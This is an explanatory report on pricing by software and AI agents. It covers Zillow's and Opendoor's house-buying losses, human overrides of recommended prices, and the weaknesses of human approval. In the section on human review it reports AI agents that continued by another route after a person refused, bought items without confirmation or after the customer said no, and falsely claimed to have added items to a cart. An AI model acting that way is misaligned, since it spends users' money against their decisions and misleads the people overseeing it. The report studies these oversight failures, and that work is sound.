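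The first results looked good. Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026) reported that houses bought in October were on course for the best margins of any October in the company's history, with over half already sold or under contract. Opendoor's *Q1 2026 Open House* (2026) reported a gross margin of 10.0%, up from 8.6% a year earlier. Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) reported another rise in margins net of repair, holding and selling costs, and said the company did not need a housing market recovery to become profitable.

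The third quarter was much worse. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026) reports a gross margin of 3.7% and a net loss of $218 million. The company wrote down its unsold houses by $53 million, nearly as much as the $57 million for all of 2025. Without the write-down, the gross margin would have been about 8.9%. Opendoor bought 4,865 houses and sold 2,728, and management admitted that it was behind on its year-end profit target.

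| Quarter | Houses bought | Share on the market for over 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 3,609 | 27% |
| Q2 2025 | 1,757 | 36% |
| Q3 2025 | 1,169 | 51% |
| Q4 2025 | 1,706 | 33% |
| Q1 2026 | 2,474 | 10% |
| Q2 2026 | about 4,400 | 9% |
| Q3 2026 | 4,865 | 18% |

Opendoor presents the falling share of old listings as a sign of healthier inventory. But the share also falls whenever a company buys a lot of houses, because a house bought last month can't have been for sale for 120 days. The share rose in 2025 partly because Opendoor had stopped buying. The rise in the latest quarter is harder to attribute to a buying slowdown, since the company was still buying heavily.

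None of this isolates the effect of the spread. Opendoor changed its spreads, inspections and mix of contracts within a few months, and a weak market can force write-downs even on sound houses. A proper test would compare houses bought in the same week at different spreads and count the defects found afterward. The results so far show that Opendoor can buy many more houses with narrower spreads, but they give little reason to think its pricing has become accurate enough to make that safe.

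### Inspecting, bidding lower and watching the acceptance rate

Inspection addresses the cause by reducing the seller's advantage. In the worked example, an inspection that cuts σ from $20,000 to $10,000 turns an average loss of about $470 per offer into a gain of about $1,340, so it is worth paying for if it costs less than about $1,300 a house. It also has to be fast. Opendoor asks owners to film the house in an app, uses AI to build a profile of its condition, and checks the profile with a standardized inspection. Nejatian said that an assessment now takes about ten minutes instead of close to a day, and that in many cases one employee audits a purchase that used to involve up to eleven people. This would ease the trade-off between speed and information if the profiles catch the defects that owners know about.

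Bid shading means bidding below one's estimate to allow for the overestimate that winning implies. In the auction example, each bidder has to shade by $11,300 against one rival and by $30,800 against nine to break even. Bidders often bid more aggressively instead when there are more rivals. Against a single informed owner, the iBuyer with a σ of $20,000 needs a spread of about $25,200 to break even, and a quarter of owners would accept at that spread.

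A high acceptance rate can be a warning. Suppose a fault in the software adds $10,000 to every estimate. The share of owners who accept jumps from 34% to 54%, and the average loss grows from $1,400 to $4,700. The firm can see the jump within days, whereas resale prices take months to arrive. But the rate means little without a comparison, because the accurate iBuyer in the table makes money with 58% of owners accepting. A rise that no change in the spread or the market explains is what should worry the buyer. (One explanation of Zillow's losses turns on its acceptance rates.)

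The contract can also make the seller share the risk. Under Opendoor's Cash Plus, which the company says made up 35% of weekly volume in early 2026, the owner receives part of the money at once and can receive more after the resale. An owner who hides a leaking roof then bears some of the cost when the house sells for less.

An iBuyer cannot correct for the winner's curse by subtracting its average past error from new estimates. If it had overvalued its purchases by $21,400 on average and subtracted that amount from every new estimate, only 7% of owners would accept. The corrected estimates for their houses would still be about $16,900 too high on average, because the owners who accept would again be those whose houses it overvalued most. Software that kept correcting until this average reached zero would end up buying nothing. To measure its accuracy properly, the firm also needs the eventual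 sale prices of the houses it failed to buy.

### What changes when the buyer can ask questions

A statistical valuation model works with the data it receives, but an AI agent could also ask the owner how old the roof is, request a photograph of the boiler, or order an inspection when the answer might change the price. In the example with 100 houses, a buyer who reliably knew which houses had the defect could offer $385,000 for each sound house, $5,000 more than before, and still make $15,000. Owners of sound houses would therefore be glad to answer. Owners of defective houses have a reason to lie, so the agent can't rely much on an answer unless it can check it or the contract makes the seller liable for it. When the agent can check answers, better capability directly reduces adverse selection.

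Agents also make it easy to collect offers. If a seller's agent can get bids from ten buying agents in a minute, each buying agent needs to lower its bid to allow for nine rivals, even if it never learns they exist. An agent that buys services by asking for quotes faces the same problem in reverse. The lowest quote tends to come from the supplier that most underestimated its own costs, and that supplier may later cut corners or ask for more money.

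The iBuyers in the property records protected themselves by avoiding the quarter of the market that was hardest to price. A language model will produce a plausible price for almost anything, including the houses the iBuyers avoided. A principal who lets an agent buy therefore has to decide when the agent should not make an offer.

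## Why Zillow lost money on houses: three explanations tested

Zillow Offers lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021 while house prices were still rising. The company blamed its price forecasts, economists pointed to adverse selection, and shareholders alleged in a lawsuit that managers had deliberately bid more than the pricing model recommended.

### From launch to closure

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States and since 2006 has published the Zestimate, a free automated estimate of a house's sale price. In April 2018 it launched Zillow Offers to buy and resell houses itself. It bought only 686 houses that year, and its pricing experts checked and adjusted the model's bids, according to *When Strength Turns Into Weakness*, a teaching case on the business by Gudigantala and Mehrotra (2024). In February 2019 co-founder Rich Barton returned as chief executive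 and set a target of $20 billion in yearly revenue within three to five years, which meant buying about 15,000 houses a quarter. Two years later Zillow was still buying fewer than 2,000 a quarter.

Zillow's margins in early 2021 were, if anything, too high. While it was growing, Zillow aimed for a return between −2% and 2% on each house before interest. In the first quarter it earned about 5.5%, according to earnings figures in shareholder Jeremy Jaeger's *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) against the company. House prices had risen faster than Zillow's models forecast, so its offers were too low to attract enough owners.

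Over the next six months, Zillow bought houses much faster than it could sell them:

| Quarter of 2021 | Bought | Sold | Owned at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,856 | 1,965 | 1,422 |
| Second | 3,805 | 2,086 | about 3,100 |
| Third | 9,680 | 3,032 | about 9,800 |

Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy houses in October. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its house-flipping business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down its unsold houses by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had yet to buy. Kahn (2021) reported in *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* that the company expected to lose 5% to 7% on the roughly 18,000 houses it owned or had agreed to buy.

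### Forecasts that lagged the market

Barton attributed the closure to house prices proving far harder to forecast than Zillow had expected. The Zestimate's published median error was 2.4% for houses already on the market and 7.49% for others. These figures are consistent with his explanation because Zillow measured the error against the price on the day of sale, as Gudigantala and Mehrotra point out, and an iBuyer has to predict the price several months ahead.

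Forecast error can cause a large loss even if prices never fall. Suppose prices have been rising 2% a month and a model projects that rate forward. It forecasts that a house will gain 8.2% over the next four months. If growth then slows to 0.5% a month, the house gains only 2%. The forecast is about six percentage points too high, roughly the size of the loss Zillow expected. The same model would have forecast too low while price growth was speeding up, which matches Zillow's unexpectedly large profits at the start of the year.

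The market did cool that summer. Kahn cites Bank of America research showing that year-on-year growth in sales of houses priced between $250,000 and $500,000 was 48% in May 2021 and later fell to about 3%. These figures show buyers becoming scarcer, but they don't measure prices.

The bank also examined more than 300 houses that Zillow had for sale. On average, Zillow had first listed them for 5% more than it paid, then cut the price by about 6%. Selling at the reduced price would mean a loss of about 2%. The initial markup is consistent with an honest forecasting mistake, since a company that knew it had overpaid would have had less reason to expect a profit. However, the sample excluded houses that had already sold, probably at better prices.

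### Owners who knew their houses better

MIT economist Bill Wheaton gave the adverse-selection explanation in Michigan Public's *Zillow will stop buying and renovating homes*. He argued that the people who choose to sell to an iBuyer are those with hard-to-sell houses.

Wheaton's argument applies to any iBuyer and includes no data on Zillow's houses. It also doesn't by itself explain the timing of the losses. Owners already knew more about their houses than Zillow did in early 2021, when Zillow was earning more than it had planned. If adverse selection caused the later losses, something must have made it worse that summer.

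Repair costs are one possible explanation. Zillow normally inspected a house after the owner accepted its first offer, then deducted the cost of repairs. A former employee quoted in Jaeger's complaint said that by June or July 2021 Zillow often waived part or all of that deduction. If one house needs $2,000 of repairs and another needs $20,000, waiving the full deduction gives the second owner ten times as much extra money. The waivers would therefore appeal most to owners of houses in the worst condition, even though Zillow could see the damage.

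Zillow also extended its automated offers to more houses. In February it began using the Zestimate as its initial cash offer on about 900,000 houses, and in June it expected a new version of the model to raise that number by 30%. Buchak and colleagues had found that iBuyers protected themselves by avoiding the houses that were hardest to price, so making offers on more houses could have weakened that protection. It is unknown whether the added houses were harder to price.

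### Project Ketchup

The third explanation is that Zillow lost money because of an overlay, an adjustment that management adds to all of a model's prices at once. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Jaeger's complaint, a senior manager called that spring's shortfall in purchases "code red". Zillow then started "Project Ketchup", a pun on catching up with Opendoor. Zillow's software began adding amounts to the prices analysts had worked out, including a "gross pricing overlay" of up to 7%.

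Former employees gave Jaeger's lawyers more figures. One who worked on forecasts remembered an overlay averaging about 4% around the start of June and 7% to 8% by July. The July average is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's maximum of 7%. A pricing analyst remembered additions of about $10,000 at first and larger ones later, including $75,000 on a house he had valued at $800,000. He said that the software applied them to about 10% of offers at first and 90% by September, and that analysts couldn't change them.

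Other changes made selling to Zillow more attractive. Gudigantala and Mehrotra report that it cut its fee to 1%, when Opendoor charged 5%. One of the former employees said average spending on repairs fell from $8,000–$10,000 a house to about $4,500. Contractors began refusing the work, according to the complaint, and houses sat empty at a reported cost of about $225 a day. A 60-day delay would cost $13,500, or 3.4% of the price of a $400,000 house. Zillow blamed weak third-quarter sales on limits to its renovation and resale capacity, though Barton attributed those limits to a shortage of labor and supplies.

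These accounts come from one side of a lawsuit and rely heavily on unnamed former employees. The analyst also had a reason to defend his valuations, because Zillow graded him on their accuracy. When he reviewed houses that had failed to sell, he always concluded they would have sold at his price.

The witnesses also disagree about what the overlay was. The forecaster said that Zillow added it without changing its algorithms. The analyst thought the additions reflected the prices Zillow's machine-learning team expected in 60 to 90 days, though he could not say why he thought so. When analysts complained that the additions were too large, the machine-learning team insisted they were correct. If the analyst was right, the overlay was itself a price forecast, and Barton and Jaeger may be blaming the same number.

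Zillow had a reason to raise its offers, because its forecasts had been too low. But raising the purchase price by 7% to 8% would have turned its first-quarter return of 5.5% into a loss of 1.5% to 2.5%, already at the edge of its planned range, even if the market had kept rising as before. The expected loss of 5% to 7% was 2.5 to 5.5 points worse, although the company may not have measured the two figures in the same way. Slower price growth, the lower fee, neglected repairs and worse houses could all have contributed to the difference. Zillow also told investors that it was updating its models to catch up with rising prices. If the updates worked, the overlay may have corrected for the same rise a second time.

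### The overlay in the offer model

The offer model for a $400,000 house shows how an overlay affects both acceptance and losses. Without an overlay, the iBuyer offers $20,000 less than its estimate. An overlay of 7% adds $28,000, so the iBuyer offers $8,000 more than its estimate. As before, estimates have a standard deviation of $20,000, and owners accept any offer of $388,000 or more.

| | No overlay | 7% overlay | 7% overlay, perfect estimates |
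|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who accept | 34% | 84% | 100% |
| Average overvaluation of houses bought | $21,400 | $5,800 | $0 |
| Average loss per house bought | $1,400 | $13,800 | $8,000 |
| Loss per 100 offers | $47,000 | $1.16 million | $800,000 |

The iBuyer loses ten times as much on each house and buys many more houses, so its total loss grows about 24-fold. Adverse selection weakens because nearly everyone accepts, so the iBuyer no longer buys mainly the houses it has overvalued. Most of the loss now comes from the $8,000 it deliberately pays above its estimate. Even if its estimates were perfect, it would still lose more than two-thirds as much in total.

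Zillow's purchases grew about fivefold between the first and third quarters, while acceptances in the model grow only about 2.4-fold. An overlay of this size would therefore explain only part of the growth, and the rest would have to come from other changes, such as more requests for offers or the lower fee.

A high acceptance rate can't show whether the overlay or the forecast caused the losses. If the model's estimates were all $28,000 too high and nobody added an overlay, the iBuyer would make the same offers, buy the same houses and lose the same amount. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the company's internal record of how it set each offer.

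### Opendoor in the same market

All iBuyers faced the same rising market in 2021, yet Gudigantala and Mehrotra conclude that only Zillow suffered losses this severe. Opendoor also lost money that year, but its total loss includes staff, software and other overheads, so it is weak evidence about the prices Opendoor paid for houses. Opendoor's profitable first quarter of 2022 is better evidence, because the company was probably then selling many of the houses it had bought the previous autumn.

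Opendoor's results make it unlikely that a general change in the market alone caused Zillow's losses. Zillow's forecasts could still have been at fault, because its models may have been worse than Opendoor's. Gudigantala and Mehrotra suggest that Zillow's shorter experience as an iBuyer made this more likely.

Zillow's high bids may also have improved Opendoor's results. Suppose both companies' valuations have independent errors of the size in the worked example, and only Zillow adds $28,000 to its offers. Zillow would make the higher offer on roughly five houses out of six. Owners who compared offers would sell Zillow many of the houses that Opendoor had also overvalued, so Opendoor would avoid overpaying for them.

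### What the lawsuit could have settled

The lawsuit, *Jaeger v. Zillow*, concerned what Zillow told investors between August and November 2021. Jaeger alleged that executives attributed the growth in purchases to better algorithms, lasting cost savings and strong demand while concealing the overlays and the strain on contractors. Zillow denied fraud. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that in 2022 Zillow argued it had disclosed the "inherent pricing risks" of the business from the first day. KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* reports that its lawyers later described Zillow Offers as a business decision that had not worked out.

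In December 2022 a federal court in Washington State refused to dismiss most of the case. According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc*, the court found that Jaeger had plausibly alleged misleading statements on all three subjects. It dismissed the claims tied to one statement about the future. At that stage, a court assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the court did not decide how large the overlays were or whether they caused the losses.

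A judge had scheduled the trial for September 2027, but on 28 October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). Zillow (2026) put its own cost at $165 million after expected insurance payments. The settlement still needs a judge's approval. If the judge approves it, there will be no trial, and the pricing records may never become public.

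Those records could have separated the explanations. The former employees described spreadsheets that contained a value for each house before the overlay and a dashboard that tracked offers and acceptances. An expert could have compared the original forecasts with later sale prices, including those of houses whose owners turned Zillow down. Each explanation, taken alone, predicts a different result:

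| Explanation | Forecasts for houses Zillow bought | Forecasts for houses whose owners refused |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error across the market | Too high | Too high |
| Adverse selection | Too high | About right or too low |
| Overlay added to a sound forecast | About right | About right |

The expert could also have compared houses bought with an overlay to houses bought without one in the same city and week. That would largely remove the effect of the slowing market, though the two groups might still differ if Zillow added overlays mainly to houses it particularly wanted. Comparing cities would be less reliable, because managers may have used the largest overlays where prices were rising fastest, and those markets may also have slowed the most.

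### Which remedy would have helped

The public evidence best fits a combination of the explanations. Zillow's forecasts were too low in early 2021, its managers probably raised offers too much in response, and the market then slowed. The managers' increases explain the sudden rise in purchases better than forecast error alone, if former employees are right about their size. Adverse selection has the weakest evidence specific to Zillow, but waiving repair costs could have made that problem worse.

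What Zillow should fix depended on how much it blamed each cause. If it mainly blamed its forecasts, it needed a better model or a way to resell houses sooner. If it blamed adverse selection, it needed to restrict the software to fewer kinds of houses, with no offers on any it could not inspect properly. Neither remedy would stop a manager from adding 7% to every price.

Zillow needed a check on management. It could have required someone with no purchase target to approve any change that applied to all offers, and reported the model's valuation separately from the price paid. An expiry date on such changes would also have helped. The former forecaster thought that Project Ketchup wound down around August, once Zillow was on course for its target, but that the overlay stayed in place.

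An AI agent would need the same check. A manager who tells it to buy 3,000 houses this quarter may raise every offer without setting a percentage increase, and a more capable agent may simply be better at reaching the target.

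## Human approval and override of recommended prices

Zillow's analysts reportedly couldn't change the amounts that software added to their valuations. Most firms that price with software give their staff more control. A manager can accept a recommended price or override it by entering a different one. Sometimes the approval is only nominal because the manager lacks the time or information to disagree.

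At the online fashion retailer Zalando, software sets most prices, and category managers override some of them with larger discounts. A pricing manager in each country then approves the overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products. As Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues explain in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024), the pricing manager checks only whether the overall discount fits the country's business constraints. The manager therefore approves the discounts on individual products without assessing each one.

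### When an override adds value

An override helps if the person has information that the software lacks and an incentive to use it well. Suppose a hotel's booking data justify raising a room's price by €10, while roadworks missing from the software's data justify cutting it by €6. A manager who combines the two facts would raise the price by €4, which is the best change. One who accepts the software's recommendation sets the price €6 too high, and one who ignores it and cuts the price by €6 sets it €10 too low. In the model used in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023), lost profit grows with the square of the pricing error, so ignoring the software would lose the hotel almost three times as much as accepting its price. A manager whose employer rewards full rooms might cut the price anyway.

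Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested overrides of stocking decisions, rather than prices, at a retailer of replacement car parts. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that software has little sales history for a new product. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar pattern in a large retailer's forecasts. Overrides helped when data were scarce or conditions were uncertain, but could do harm when managers faced pressure from others or had the wrong incentives.

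Zalando tested price overrides in two randomized experiments. The first ran for 15 days, covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and blocked only the half of the overrides that the company's forecasts ranked lowest. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. The profit percentage is inflated because losses on some of the products made the base small. The second experiment ran for 13 days, covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override. Among products with an override, revenue fell by 38% and profit showed no statistically significant change. Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit.

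Zalando's category managers follow fashion trends that don't yet appear in sales data. However, they give a product the same discount in every country, while the software can vary it by country. Both experiments may undervalue the managers' discounts, because a dress that doesn't sell within two weeks may sell for much less at the end of the season. Three of the four researchers also worked for Zalando.

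### Accepting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a computer's advice when it is better than one's own judgment. The psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it in 2015 in people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake. An acceptance rate alone can't reveal either error, since a manager should accept every price if the software is excellent.

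Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied 374,366 observations of markdown decisions from seven clearance sales at the clothing chain Zara. Zara's software had increased clearance revenue by 5.8% in a two-country pilot. Yet in the winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores accepted only 61.0% of its recommendations, and franchise managers accepted 46.4%. Managers often cut prices that the software had recommended leaving unchanged.

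Zara paid its managers in proportion to revenue, so they had no financial reason to do this. But their old weekly reports had shown stock and how fast it sold, and they were used to selling at least 90% of each line. Suppose a shop has 100 dresses and can sell 70 at €20 or 95 at €14. The higher price brings in €1,400 and the lower one €1,330, but only the lower one sells at least 90% of the dresses. Zara first added a revenue measure to the screen, but this had no significant effect. After it also added a reference point for judging that figure, franchise managers' acceptance of the recommended prices rose by 9.5 percentage points.

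Managers of Zara's own stores overrode recommended prices more often when they had more prices to set, apparently because they merged price groups to simplify the job. Franchise managers with more prices to set showed a weak tendency to accept more recommendations.

The default strongly influenced prices at the nine mostly family-run hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied. Their data cover about 14 months and nearly six million daily observations of room prices. Managers could accept a recommendation with one click, but to enter their own price they had to open another screen and type it in. When managers changed a price that had matched the previous recommendation, 84% of the changes copied the new one exactly. The share rose to 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. Across all price changes, including those where the price already differed from the recommendation, it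 was about two-thirds.

Delay was a bigger problem than copying. The recommended price changed about once a week on average, but managers changed the actual price only every 35 days. The researchers estimate that managers reduced the losses from mispricing by only 1% to 2% compared with never changing a price, and that letting the software set prices would have reduced them by 4% to 36%. About four-fifths of the gain would come from more frequent changes. These estimates come from a model, since no hotel let the software set its prices, and the data came from the company that sells the recommendations.

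The need for approval may also have distorted the recommendations. Garcia and colleagues infer that the software exaggerated price changes by about 20% to get busy managers to act. If the booking data justified a €10 increase, the software would recommend €12, and a manager who accepted would raise the price by €2 too much.

Targets can push people either way. A manager with a target for purchases has a reason to override a cautious model, as Zillow's overlays did, while a manager whose employer tracks acceptance has a reason to agree. (The Justice Department's case against RealPage includes the settings by which landlords accepted recommended rents automatically.)

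### Does a person in the loop make delegated pricing safe?

The usual case for human approval is that no bad price can take effect if a person has to approve each one. It relies on five premises:

1. The person notices the bad price.
2. The person understands why it is bad.
3. The person has time to examine it.
4. The person has the authority to stop it.
5. The person has an incentive to stop it.

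If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

People stop noticing harmful requests when almost every request is harmless. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its programming agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when Anthropic had testers review requests that included dangerous commands, they stopped only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to the developer site Hyrax. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89%. However, Anthropic was promoting that classifier, and a dangerous command may be harder to recognize than a pricing error such as a $6 coat.

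*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people using a simulated AI assistant for everyday tasks, including purchases. In one group, 34 people had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. They approved the unrequested actions 40.3% of the time, and about a third of participants let the assistant buy a $25 airport lounge pass. Some may have noticed that an action was unrequested and not minded, since no real money was at stake and 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport. Approval still offered some protection, because participants blocked most of the unrequested actions.

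A person may also notice a price without knowing why the agent chose it. Someone asked to approve $61 for a coat can't tell from the request whether the agent misread the cost or the stock level. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out more generally that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. The agent's own summaries aren't a reliable substitute for that information. In a grocery task in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the agent claimed to have added items that were missing from the final cart.

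A person's authority over an agent depends on whether the agent can proceed after the person refuses. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests and then watched it continue by another route. *ShopSimulator* (2026) tested an older model, Claude 4 Sonnet, on simulated shopping. Nearly 80% of the model's errors at the purchase step were purchases it made without confirming the details or after the customer had said no. A model may not follow a refusal written into the conversation, but a payment system that requires the person's approval can stop the purchase.

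Reviewers' incentives are hard to get right because delays usually burden the reviewer, while the firm bears most of the loss from a bad price. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and the need to keep work moving more than growing trust. Zara's managers show that aligning reviewers' pay with the firm's interests isn't always enough. A warning adds little protection if dismissing it is the quickest way to finish, as happened before a mistaken trade at Citigroup.

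### How many seconds each price gets

A reviewer who spends six hours a day on nothing but prices has 21,600 seconds to divide among them.

| Prices to approve in a day | Seconds for each |
|---|---|
| 50 | 432 |
| 200 | 108 |
| 2,700 | 8 |
| 39,000 | 0.6 |

At the start of the winter 2010 sale, a Zara country manager had a little over 200 price groups to consider each week, which is a manageable number. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action. At that pace, a reviewer could get through 2,700 prices in a six-hour day, though with the results described above. An average product category at Zalando contains about 39,000 products. Spending one minute on each would take 650 hours, or one such day for 108 reviewers.

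Whether a minute of review is worth paying for depends on how much an error would cost. At $30 an hour, the minute costs 50 cents. If one price in 1,000 is seriously wrong and the reviewer always catches it, review saves money only when the average error would cost more than $500. An error in the price of a pair of socks rarely costs that much. A buyer who overpays by 5% on a $400,000 house loses $20,000, so an hour of review is cheap by comparison.

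### Reviewing exceptions and random samples

A firm with too many prices to review can have software flag the unusual ones and put the rest into effect automatically. Suppose the firm makes 10,000 price changes a day and 20 are seriously wrong. A reviewer who had to approve every change would have about two seconds for each. If the reviewer caught 5% of the errors, as Anthropic's tired testers did, they would stop one of the 20.

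Now suppose the software flags 240 changes, including 12 of the 20 errors. Five hours of review allow 75 seconds for each change. In another of Yan's groups, a model screened the assistant's 18 actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants blocked 54% of the unrequested actions. At that rate, the reviewer would stop six or seven pricing errors. The two rates come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the flags would need to include only two of the 20 errors to do better than approving everything.

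The remaining hour can go to checking 60 random unflagged prices, at a minute each. This sample has only about a 5% chance of including any of the eight errors that the software missed, but it is useful for detecting widespread faults. If a fault affected 10% of unflagged prices, a sample of 60 would miss it less than once in 500 tries. The checks also test the filter. If n random checks find no errors, the error rate among unflagged prices is probably below 3/n, so 50 days without an error, or 3,000 checks, would suggest a rate below 0.1%.

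Garcia and colleagues note that some pricing companies already apply changes within a set range automatically and ask for approval outside it. Approval may be a weak check on large changes, because managers in the hotel data were most likely to copy the recommendation when it had moved furthest. A reviewer should therefore see why the software flagged a price and what evidence supports that price, not only an "accept" button. A size limit also misses small changes that apply everywhere, such as a 7% overlay on every offer when the limit is 10%.

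An AI agent shouldn't decide for itself when to skip human approval. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave 16 models shopping tasks and told them that the customer didn't want to be disturbed unless necessary. The models went further towards buying than 15 human judges would have allowed, even when the models had reported that important product information was missing. Letting customers decide when to be asked has a different problem, because they may approve actions they didn't request. Yan asked a third group to set rules for spending, sending messages, deleting files and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some of this group non-randomly, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable.

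Reviewers may use their attention better by approving a plan than by approving each step. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. A retailer could review the markdown rule for a season, with its expected revenue and leftover stock, before the software applies it to thousands of products. The reviewer would still need to check a sample of the resulting prices, because software can carry out a sensible plan badly.

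Software can also screen managers' overrides. Huelden and colleagues propose blocking the ones that rank lowest in Zalando's forecasts. In their second experiment, blocking the lower-ranked half increased profit, but not by a statistically significant amount. The forecasts also lack information that only the managers have, so a manager with good information about a new trend would need a way to appeal.

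## Narrow objectives and what the principal actually wants

A reviewer can stop a price that looks like a mistake. It is harder to object when the software has followed the firm's instructions exactly but those instructions left something out.

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a firm tells a system to maximize in place of what the firm wants. A shop's owner may want to be in business in twenty years with a good reputation, but the shop's software maximizes this week's profit because the till records that every night.

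Better forecasts can prevent losses from prediction error, but they don't prevent losses from a narrow objective and may even make them worse, because the software gets closer to the wrong target.

### What this week's profit leaves out

Some costs arrive later. A customer caught in a storm may pay $40 for an umbrella and never come back. The till records the sale that day, but the lost business shows up as slightly lower sales over the following months.

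Pricing software can also harm people outside the firm. A retailer whose software offers cheap deliveries at 5 a.m. may sell more but wake the neighbours. This is a failure of the objective only if the owner cares about the neighbours or the law makes the retailer pay for disturbing them. Otherwise, the software has done what its principal wanted.

Finally, there are rules that the principal wouldn't break at any price, such as not lying to suppliers. These rules can't go into the formula as costs, because if the software subtracts $500 for each lie, it will lie whenever a lie earns more than $500.

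### The price of goodwill

Suppose a shop sells 100 − p units in a period at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs it $20. Customers think $50 is fair. Each dollar above that costs the shop $15 in later profit, because some of them go elsewhere. For prices of $50 or more:

profit this period = (p − 20) × (100 − p)

later loss = 15 × (p − 50)

| Price | Profit this period | Later loss | Total |
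|---|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| $52.50 | $1,544 | $38 | $1,506 |
| $55.00 | $1,575 | $75 | $1,500 |
| $60.00 | $1,600 | $150 | $1,450 |

Software that maximizes this period's profit charges $60. The best price for the owner is $52.50, where a small increase would add as much to profit now as it would take away later.

A less accurate program could do better here. If it underestimated demand as 90 − p, it would charge $55 and leave the shop with $1,500 in total, $50 more than the program with the perfect forecast.

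A short price experiment can't find the best price. Suppose a chain charges $52.50 in some branches and $60 in others for one month. The $60 branches earn $56 more each, so the software chooses $60, and a bigger test would only make the chain more confident in that choice. Over the next year, however, the $60 branches each earn about $9 a month less than the others, so their early lead disappears about six months after the test ends.

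Even a chain that kept watching might miss the $9 difference. If each branch's monthly profit varies randomly by about $80, or 5%, the chain would need to follow about 50 branches in each group for the full year to distinguish that difference from chance at two standard errors. A reinforcement-learning program that counts future profit has a similar difficulty. Unless its data include some measure of goodwill, it will tend to attribute a loss in June to the price in June, even if earlier prices caused it.

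### Sydney in 2014 and Instacart in 2025

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. CNN Money (2014) reported that as people tried to leave the area, fares on the ride-hailing service Uber rose to four times their earlier level. Uber's software raises fares automatically when requests outnumber the available cars, and the company at first defended this "surge pricing" as a way to bring in more drivers. Eight days later, Uber's fuller reply, *An Apology* (Curran, 2014), called the failure to stop the surge immediately "the wrong decision". Uber gave free rides out of the area and refunded the higher fares.

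Uber's software had estimated demand correctly, and there was good reason to bring in more cars. But raising fares also favors riders who can pay more, and Uber would not want to allocate cars that way among people fleeing a siege. It could have paid drivers extra itself and left fares unchanged.

Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, let retailers test different prices for the same product on different customers. Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) describes the aim as helping retailers learn what customers would pay. On 9 December 2025, the product-testing organization Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups published an investigation in which 437 shoppers in four cities filled carts at the same time. Prices differed by as much as 23% between customers, according to CX Dive. Groundwork Collaborative, one of the advocacy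 groups, estimated in *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) that the practice could cost a family up to $1,200 a year. That is the group's upper figure, and a family that sometimes got the lower price would lose less.

Instacart ended the tests on 22 December. According to PYMNTS's *Instacart Halts Algorithmic Price Testing Following Consumer Reports Study*, the company said that they had "missed the mark for some customers", but also complained of misconceptions in the news coverage. Quartz reports that Instacart promised the same prices to families buying the same items from the same store at the same time, and that the tests had been available to ten retail partners since 2023. A test that measures whether a shopper buys eggs at the higher price today can't measure how that shopper will feel two years later on learning that a neighbour paid less.

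Both companies reversed a decision that their software had carried out correctly, which is good evidence that the objective was too narrow. Neither company said in its reply how many customers it lost, so the cases don't show that gentler pricing would have earned more.

### A vending machine judged on its bank balance

Language-model agents write out much of their reasoning, so researchers can see how they pursue an objective as well as how much they earn. The longest-running public test is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the testing company Andon Labs. It was designed to measure whether a model could keep a simple business going for a long time. Each task was easy, but performance often deteriorated as the simulation went on.

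In the current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and customers ask for refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model is told it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

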